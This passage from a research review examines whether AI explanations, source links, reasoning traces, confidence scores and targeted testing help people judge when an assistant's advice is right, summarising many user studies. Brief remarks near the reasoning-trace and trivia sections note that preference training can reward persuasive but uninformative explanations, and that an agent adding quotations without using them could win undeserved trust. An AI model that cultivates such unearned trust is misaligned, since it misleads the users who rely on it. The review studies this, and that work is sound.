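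*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

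Experiments can also test doctors in conditions closer to their ordinary work. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a simulated intensive care unit where physicians assessed six patients with sepsis. They reviewed each patient's data and examined a mannequin before choosing a treatment. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe.

### The results taken together

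Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. Providing explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference. This is the broadest evidence that explanations have not generally closed this gap, but it concerns overall performance, not how well people told right advice from wrong.

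More recent results remain mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of explanations and other ways to improve reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Seven reported positive effects on appropriate reliance, five reported negative effects and six found no clear effect. These counts give small and large studies equal weight, so they do not measure the average effect.

Much of this evidence also comes from artificial settings. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Participants in the apartment experiment earned a flat $2.50, with nothing extra for catching a mistake, although Bansal and colleagues paid theirs for each correct answer. The results for doctors suggest that overreliance is not limited to paid crowd workers, but they come from written cases and test scans, where a mistake could not harm a patient.

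### Explanations as a sign of competence

These results may arise because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without assessing the explanation's content. If so, any explanation should raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The results for beer reviews and logic questions fit this prediction, and the results for placebic explanations fit it at least for trust ratings.

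People sometimes take an explanation as a sign that a model is competent, but not always. People who saw a model's formula for apartment prices did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments than people who didn't see it. On book reviews, explanations helped people resist wrong advice. Clinicians were no more vulnerable to a biased model when it came with heat maps.

### The effort of checking

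Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time and checking always lets a person find and correct the mistake. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent, and accepting the advice without checking may be sensible.

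The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 paid online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In some versions, it also drew its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong advice |
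|---|---|
| Drew the path on a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the path on a large maze | Fell |
| Gave the path in words, such as "left, up, right" | No clear change |
| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

These results support the account well. A drawn path saves a lot of work on a large maze but little on a small one, and written directions are slow to follow on any maze. People also did not accept more wrong advice with written directions than with no explanation, which is evidence against the competence account. The researchers had predicted that drawn paths would help on medium mazes too, but the paths did not, perhaps because those mazes weren't hard enough.

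The account may also explain some of the earlier failures. Checking a written argument about a logic question can take as much thought as answering the question, and only 2% of participants who described how they used the AI on that task mentioned using explanations to check its reasoning. But most of those experiments didn't measure the effort of checking, and without that measurement it is easy to attribute a failure afterward to an explanation that didn't save enough work. The maze experiments are much stronger evidence because they varied the effort deliberately.

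They also gave explanations an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in its explanation. By contrast, a model that misreads an X-ray can still highlight exactly the area a doctor would expect.

### Whether an explanation can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, a path drawn through a large maze is quick to check, even though finding one is slow. Similarly, a passage from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm lets readers verify an answer about his birthplace. But highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to criticise the film.

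Whether an explanation helps someone check a prediction depends as much on the question as on the type of explanation. A path to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but not that it is the nearest exit. To check that, the person would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Some predictions can't be verified at all when someone has to act on them. For example, no explanation can show a judge whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the answer depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

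If people could recognise every right answer and solve the remaining cases themselves, the share of correct decisions would be

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

where *p* is the model's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 83.5% of the time, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835 = 96.7%. Even a model that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

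Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. All five results involving explanations that they judged to allow verification showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it with advice and confidence scores alone. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. Four of the five successes were also question-answering tasks, so the kind of task may account for part of the difference.

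An explanation that shows a flaw in the model's reasoning is less useful than one that lets the user verify the answer. If a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, which could still be right. She then has to make the diagnosis herself, so the model has saved her no time. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, though they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's strengths and weaknesses over time.

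The meal experiment shows that people can miss a model's mistake even when its explanation is easy to check. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that one was missing. Nearly half of the people without AI identified the right ingredient for these meals, but only 8% of those immediately shown the AI's suggestion and explanation did. Many people evidently had the knowledge and information to catch the mistake but did not use them.

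The effort and verifiability accounts are therefore best combined. An explanation has to contain something people can check against the case, and checking has to be easy enough that they do it. The competence account describes what some people do when either condition fails. The apartment experiment is a partial exception. The note about unusual apartments didn't verify any price, but it helped people who saw the formula by drawing their attention to what was unusual, and they already knew enough to doubt the model's estimate.

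### Is trust calibration a false assumption?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), lists five assumptions behind research on explainable AI that they consider false, the fifth being that explanations can calibrate users' trust. The paper covers post-hoc explanations of complex models for end users, including experts in other fields. They accept that explanation methods are useful for debugging.

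Afroogh and colleagues argue that people take explanations as a sign that a system is competent and defer to it even when it is wrong. They propose that qualified experts test and certify AI systems. They compare this to medicine, where doctors rely on clinical trials of acetaminophen (paracetamol) even though how the drug works is not fully understood. They also recommend safeguards that make users stop and think, such as asking them why a recommendation might be wrong.

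Some of the evidence Afroogh and colleagues cite is weaker than it appears. They present the competence account as a finding of the meal experiment, but Buçinca and colleagues, who ran that experiment, were describing earlier studies. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues also cite the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw biased advice with explanations, but accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the same kind of advice came without explanations, so the explanations did not cause the fall.

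The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that explanations can reduce overreliance even when people aren't forced to engage with them, which refutes the claim that explanations never improve reliance. But these experiments support explanations that make an answer easy to check, a condition that Fok and Weld also emphasize. Most post-hoc explanations don't make checking easier. Explanations therefore help people judge a model's predictions only under certain conditions, which LIME and SHAP rarely meet.

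According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), explanations of complex models may not justify any intuitive interpretation, and users cannot tell from an explanation whether its assumptions hold. The paper proposes adding an "explanation card" with the missing information. This could stop a loan applicant from misreading an attribution as advice about what to change. However, a card takes effort to read, and an applicant who reads an explanation correctly may still be unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

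Certification can establish how accurate a system is on average, or for a particular group of patients, which a doctor needs to know before using it. But it cannot identify which of her next ten patients the system is likely to misdiagnose.

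## Whether explanations help people judge a language model's answers

A language model's explanation often contains facts that a user can look up, whereas a heat map on an X-ray gives a doctor little to check. For example, if an assistant says that less than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil and gives both population figures, a user can look up the figures and do the division. Such explanations should make answers easier to check than LIME or SHAP usually do. But a user who reads an explanation without checking it may become more confident in the answer without being better informed.

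In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

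Participants then tried the same questions again, with examples of follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed only 3 of 47 final answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Over both rounds, participants found the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given them a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. In a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until reading a source. Contradictions in ChatGPT's answers also helped. It dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, which prompted a participant to check each date separately and reach the right answer.

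Nine of the 16 also assumed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Tests of faithfulness provide little support for that assumption.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 paid online workers. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional assistant called Theta also answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. The links were genuine and their contents mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

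| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| How well Theta justified right answers (out of 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| How well Theta justified wrong answers (out of 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

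People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over answers with and without links. The ratio of the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.99. In the researchers' statistical model, adding an explanation to a right answer without links multiplied the odds of people accepting it by about 1.8. Without links, people rated the explanations of right and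 wrong answers as about equally good (5.52 and 5.51). When Theta was right and gave no links, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had a similar result. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points when added to GPT-5.1's overall verdict and by 3.8 points when added to the more detailed display. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

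Links had a different effect, raising acceptance of right answers by 4 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 8, averaged over answers with and without explanations. This took the ratio from 0.90 to 1.06. The rise for right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was (p = 0.002). Links also helped people recognize weaker justifications, since with links people rated Theta's justifications lower when it was wrong.

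People rejected the most wrong answers when they had links and no explanation, but that isn't necessarily the best design for every assistant. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, links alone would have produced 69% correct answers, and links with explanations 74%. When an assistant is nearly always right, users' doubts lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

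Participants opened a link in about 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted Theta's answer the other 63%. People who ignored the links were right 24.2% of the time, and people without links were right 19.5% of the time. People who open links may be more careful in general, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of reading a source.

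### Evidence in the same window

A link takes the user to another page, which may be long and mostly irrelevant. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting the evidence next to the answer. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents with a click, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

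Only three people opened no documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted right and wrong answers about equally often. The documents may explain much of this difference, but the experiment can't establish that because every participant had them. Choosing "do more research" is also easier for a doubtful user than committing to the opposite answer.

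Warren and colleagues did vary the explanations. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither:

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Share who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

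The explanations did not detectably change how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164), though people rated both kinds as more helpful than none. The explanations reduced how much people read. Many participants apparently used the explanation as a summary of the documents, and some compared the two to check whether the model had misread its evidence. Using the explanations as summaries seems to have done little harm here, where they quoted or summarised documents that were one click away. It could do more harm if the documents were long or the model quoted them selectively.

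People who have good evidence may not need an assistant. In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and found that they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers changed the question and added the time limit partly to make people pay attention to the model. Participants also judged the documents by superficial signs. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

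An explanation can also point to evidence that the user already has. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. In one part of the game, a team answered a question, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the players added their own knowledge.

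When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one agent agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they correctly switched to its answer. Citing a clue makes an answer easy to verify because a player who knows the subject can quickly check whether the answer fits.

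However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been better at answering questions or received easier ones. Teams also gave explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of their decisions to revise an answer, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

The players also judged explanations imperfectly. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanation they would choose, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question better predicted whether the answer was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature Gor and colleagues examined that was among the best predictors of both. An agent that learned to add quotations without using them properly might therefore gain undeserved trust from users.

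### People who do not check

Giving people evidence does not ensure that they use it when they need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that included working links in its answers. Participants could also use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot was wrong about half of them.

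Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check these pages, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. People therefore checked mostly out of existing habit and did not focus on the answers that needed checking. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

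Visiting ordinary web pages was not associated with more correct answers, although consulting another AI source was. The choice of questions probably contributed to this. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots would get wrong, so they looked for ones with conflicting or partly correct sources. One asked which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. None had, but a search turned up firms and investments that met some of the conditions, and a page about one of these can make a wrong answer look confirmed. Kim and colleagues' links helped because their contents were mostly accurate and relevant, which users of a real assistant can't count on.

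The chatbot's tone also mattered. Half of the participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly remarks to the same facts. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Friendliness doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so users are better off ignoring it.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

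Sometimes users have no source to consult and can't work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this situation with high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

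The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. For each of eight problems, participants judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had answered correctly, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. R1 was right on four of the eight. One group saw only R1's answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by another model, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

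| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 60.4% |

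In a study by Palod and colleagues, the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. If the trace had only been persuasive, both should have risen. The ratio of right-answer acceptance to wrong-answer acceptance rose from 1.1 with the answer alone to 1.4 with the trace, which after rounding is the same as with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't support such a sharp distinction.

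The researchers' measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3% when people saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either two-sided arguments or the summary than with the answer alone, although the researchers say this happened only with two-sided arguments.

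The groups were too small to show that traces are informative. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points compared with the answer alone. The trace and the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by close to 14 points, but with so many comparisons, one or two differences of that size are weak evidence. The results are consistent with traces helping people a little or not at all.

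There is still a good reason to use two-sided arguments: the argument against the answer gives the user a particular step to doubt, which a one-sided argument may leave out. But the model also has to argue against right answers. People accepted right answers less often with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones, by about 6 points.

People judged R1's answers correctly equally often with two-sided arguments and with full traces, but only because half of the answers were wrong. If 90% had been right and acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have judged 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are therefore better when the assistant is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose.

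The effect of an explanation may also have depended on what the user knew. On problems that people said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with traces. On problems that people said they could solve immediately, they did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with two-sided arguments (61.5%). The second comparison involves very few judgements, but a fluent objection could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct opinion.

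People were unreliable judges of which explanations helped them. Participants rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, and full traces in only 56.5%. The trace should have been the better guide, since R1 generated it before answering, while a different model generated the argument afterwards. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

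Feeling that one understands an answer is thus a poor reason to accept it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. Those explanations tend to be detailed, and Kim and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. Training a model on people's preferences can therefore reward satisfying explanations even when they don't help anyone judge the answer.

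### Contradictions that people can see

Some explanations contain evidence against their own answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model, Theta, wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts the share at roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002).

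People who saw no explanation accepted about 73% of wrong answers, so the contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations. Seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. This comparison is also weaker evidence than the one for links, because the researchers did not plant the contradictions. They occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a careless one would lead people to reject a right answer.

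Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of contradiction, between GPT-5.1's separate verdicts from a car's photographs and from its specifications. When these verdicts conflicted, showing them to people had almost no effect on how often they rejected wrong advice, which they did in 46.2% of cases without the separate verdicts and 46.7% with them.

Agreement between the verdicts misled people. When both verdicts agreed, people who saw them accepted right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They treated the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

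Brazil's population figures show users that the answer is wrong and what the right answer is, while a conflict between photographs and specifications shows that one verdict is wrong but not which one. Ignoring the conflict was also reasonable in the used-car experiment, because the overall advice was no less reliable when the verdicts conflicted. Conflicts might be more useful in a system where they do predict mistakes, particularly if users were told this.

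Even experts can trust an agent too much when it agrees with them. In the trivia tournament, when one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Practice seems to have helped. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right agent 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. Players could see over many questions which agents were usually right, which participants in most of these experiments could not do.

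Links to accurate sources are the best-supported feature in these experiments, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and they affected people's responses to right and wrong answers differently. The evidence for two-sided arguments comes from one small experiment. Contradictions can help when they bear directly on the answer, and Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them. But nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained no contradiction, so such warnings would have missed most of its mistakes.

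## Testing an assistant on well-chosen examples

A user can also learn when to trust an assistant by checking some of its work. If the assistant has just sorted 200 messages into folders, reading them all takes a long time, and if she opens only a few, she may miss the mistakes. WYSIWYT/ML, which Kulesza and colleagues introduced in 2011, suggests which messages to check and applies each of her judgements to similar messages. WYSIWYT stands for "What You See Is What You Test", an earlier method for testing spreadsheets.

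The prototype worked with a classifier that sorted messages by topic. The user marked the classifier's choice of topic as right, wrong, "maybe right" or "maybe wrong". The program updated its suggestions whenever new messages arrived or the classifier learned from her corrections, so she could see when the assistant started doing work unlike anything she had checked.

Groce and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing from active learning, in which a program selects the examples whose labels would improve it most. In WYSIWYT/ML, the user decides when to test, and the aim is to help her find where the assistant fails.

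### Three ways to choose a test

The researchers built three versions of the program, each with its own rule for choosing messages:

| Rule | Which messages to check first | Why they might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Those with the lowest confidence | Two or more topics seem almost equally likely |
| Distance | Those least like the training messages | The classifier has learned from nothing similar |
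| Relevance | Those with the fewest of the 20 most informative words | There is little evidence for any topic |

If the topics include cars and motorcycles, the confidence rule might pick a message about towing a motorcycle behind a car. The distance rule might pick one about sailing, and the relevance rule might pick one that says only "Thanks, see you there". All three rules work with most kinds of classifier and are fast enough to run inside an email program.

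The distance rule compares messages using cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word *i* appears in each message. The result is 1 if the messages use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. If one message contains "engine" twice and "oil" once, and another contains "engine" once and "church" once, the similarity is 2/(√5 × √2) = 0.63. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the rule averages it over all the training messages.

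### How one test can cover nine messages

WYSIWYT/ML also measures coverage, the share of messages that the user has judged directly or through a similar message. In an example from Groce and colleagues, nine of ten messages are very similar and have label A, while the tenth is unlike the others and has label B. If the user checks one of the nine and finds its label right, the program counts the other eight as right too, so a single check gives 90% coverage. Checking only the tenth message gives 10%.

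The program extends a judgement only to messages that are similar and have the same label. If one of the nine messages had label B and the rest had label A, finding that label B was wrong would not show whether the other eight labels were right.

To check whether similar messages tend to share a fault, the researchers added misclassified messages to the training data with the right labels and retrained the classifier. Messages similar to the corrected ones were about twice as likely as random messages to change from a wrong label to a right one. This supports the assumption, but it shows only a tendency, which is much weaker than the certainty a reader might infer from a figure of 90% coverage.

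### Results with known answers

Groce and colleagues first tested the rules without users, on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and Enron emails with reference labels. They used naive Bayes and a support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups of examples by the widest possible gap. Each rule selected 5 to 25 items to check.

All three rules found more mistakes than random selection, and the confidence rule was best in five of the six combinations of data and classifier. The most accurate classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of the news stories, but 63% of the stories the confidence rule chose were mistakes. At those rates, a user who checked 25 stories would find about 16 mistakes with the confidence rule and about one by choosing at random.

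Groce and colleagues also simulated strategies people might use without guidance, such as checking a typical example of each topic or items full of informative words. These strategies were usually no better than random selection and sometimes worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get such items right.

If a classifier gives an item a wrong label with 95% confidence, the confidence rule puts that item near the bottom of the list. Groce and colleagues call mistakes made with more than 50% confidence "surprise failures", and the rule found almost none of the high-confidence ones. The distance rule found surprise failures significantly more often than random selection in three of the six combinations, at every confidence cut-off the researchers used between 50% and 90%. The relevance rule did so at some cut-offs in two combinations.

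Distance worked poorly for naive Bayes on the newsgroup posts. Groce and colleagues suspect that most mistakes there came from overlapping topics, which would make the misclassified posts ambiguous but not unusual. No single rule finds every kind of mistake, and they suggest combining rules, though they did not test this.

### Ten minutes with 48 users

The user study had 48 participants, most of them students and none studying computer science. Each person used all three versions of WYSIWYT/ML and a version without suggestions or inferred judgements. They had ten minutes with each version to find mistakes among 200 messages, 30 of which the classifier had mislabelled.

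| | Confidence | Distance | Relevance | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found (of 30) | 12.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Helpfulness (out of 7) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes with the confidence rule as they did unaided, but they still missed more than half of them. One of the hardest to find was in a short message asking about Mission Aviation Fellowship, which belonged under religion but which the classifier had confidently labelled as about computers. The relevance rule gave this message top priority, and 19 of 23 people using that rule found the mistake, compared with 9 of 24 using the confidence rule. This is a single message that the researchers picked because it was difficult, but the result fits those from the tests without users.

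On average, participants made 55 judgements per session, which covered 117 of the 200 messages. The same judgements covered 623 messages when the researchers applied them to a larger set of 1,448.

The inferred approvals matched the reference labels 92% of the time, as often as the participants' own approvals did. This is a modest improvement over approving messages at random, which would have matched about 85% of the time because the classifier had labelled 85% of the messages correctly. The inferred rejections were right only 19% of the time. Since about 15% of all the labels were wrong, a message that the program rejected was hardly more likely to be mislabelled than one picked at random.

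Part of the reason may be that the program defined similarity loosely. It extended a judgement to any message with the same label and a cosine similarity above 0.05. With plain word counts, two messages of 50 different words each would pass this test if they shared just three words.

The wrong rejections did little harm, because there were only about seven inferred rejections per session and users could look at them again. Wrong approvals matter more. Kulesza and colleagues say users could safely skip the inferred approvals, but there were about 55 per session, so at an 8% error rate, users who skipped them would miss about four mistakes.

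The study compared WYSIWYT/ML with unaided testing, not with explanations of the classifier's predictions, so it does not show that testing works better than explaining. The researchers meant testing to complement explanation. The unaided version lacked both suggestions and inferred judgements, so the study also can't show how much each contributed. It did not measure whether participants later relied on the classifier more appropriately, or whether people would test an assistant without a researcher asking them to.

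### Finding mistakes and estimating accuracy

Tests that are good at finding mistakes make a classifier look less accurate than it is. A user who saw that 63% of the news stories she chose were misclassified might abandon a classifier that was right 96.5% of the time. To estimate accuracy, she needs to test a random sample or correct for how she chose the tests.

Suppose a classifier has low confidence in 20 of 100 messages and high confidence in the other 80. The user checks ten random messages from each group and finds six mistakes in the low-confidence group and one in the high-confidence group. She found mistakes in seven of the 20 messages she checked, or 35%, but weighting each group by its size gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which is a fair estimate for all 100 messages.

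Active testing uses more elaborate versions of this correction. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied active testing to a language model on four text-classification tasks, using a second model to choose which items people should label. This gave more accurate estimates of the model's error from few labels. Longer answers are harder to handle. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) points out that one recent method turns each input into a true-or-false question, which is poorly suited to long text.

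A small sample supports only a limited conclusion, even if it is random. If a user checks 30 random outputs and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Showing confidence, accuracy and known failures

Testing takes effort, so designers often show users evidence of reliability that somebody else has collected. The simplest option is to display the model's confidence in each output. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to use the model's instead. Some were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

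People who saw the model's confidence used its predictions more often when confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it used them about equally often at every level. Displaying confidence therefore helped people match their reliance to the model's reliability, but it did not make their final answers more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model even when its confidence was low. Recognising a doubtful prediction helped little because they had no better answer.

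In a second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart instead. They used the model's predictions about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, like the people who had no extra information. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an explanation and evidence of reliability, and it favours the confidence score. But each group had only nine people, and the model's confidence was well calibrated, which users can't assume of other systems.

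Stated accuracy is a single figure for the whole system, and people may misread it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that telling people a model was 50% accurate increased their trust in it, even though there were only two possible answers and guessing would do as well. Expressing the accuracy as a frequency almost eliminated this effect.

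People also consider the accuracy they see for themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that the effect of stated accuracy can change once people observe how the model performs. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores together. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), they found that confidence scores had little effect on trust, while both kinds of accuracy had more.

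A description of where a model fails is more specific than an overall accuracy figure. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". The 225 participants each had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A simulated AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items but only 40% or 20% of the items in two difficult groups. Some participants saw a warning on the difficult items.

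People who had the AI with warnings were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people without AI, but they were not detectably more accurate overall than people who had the AI without warnings. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

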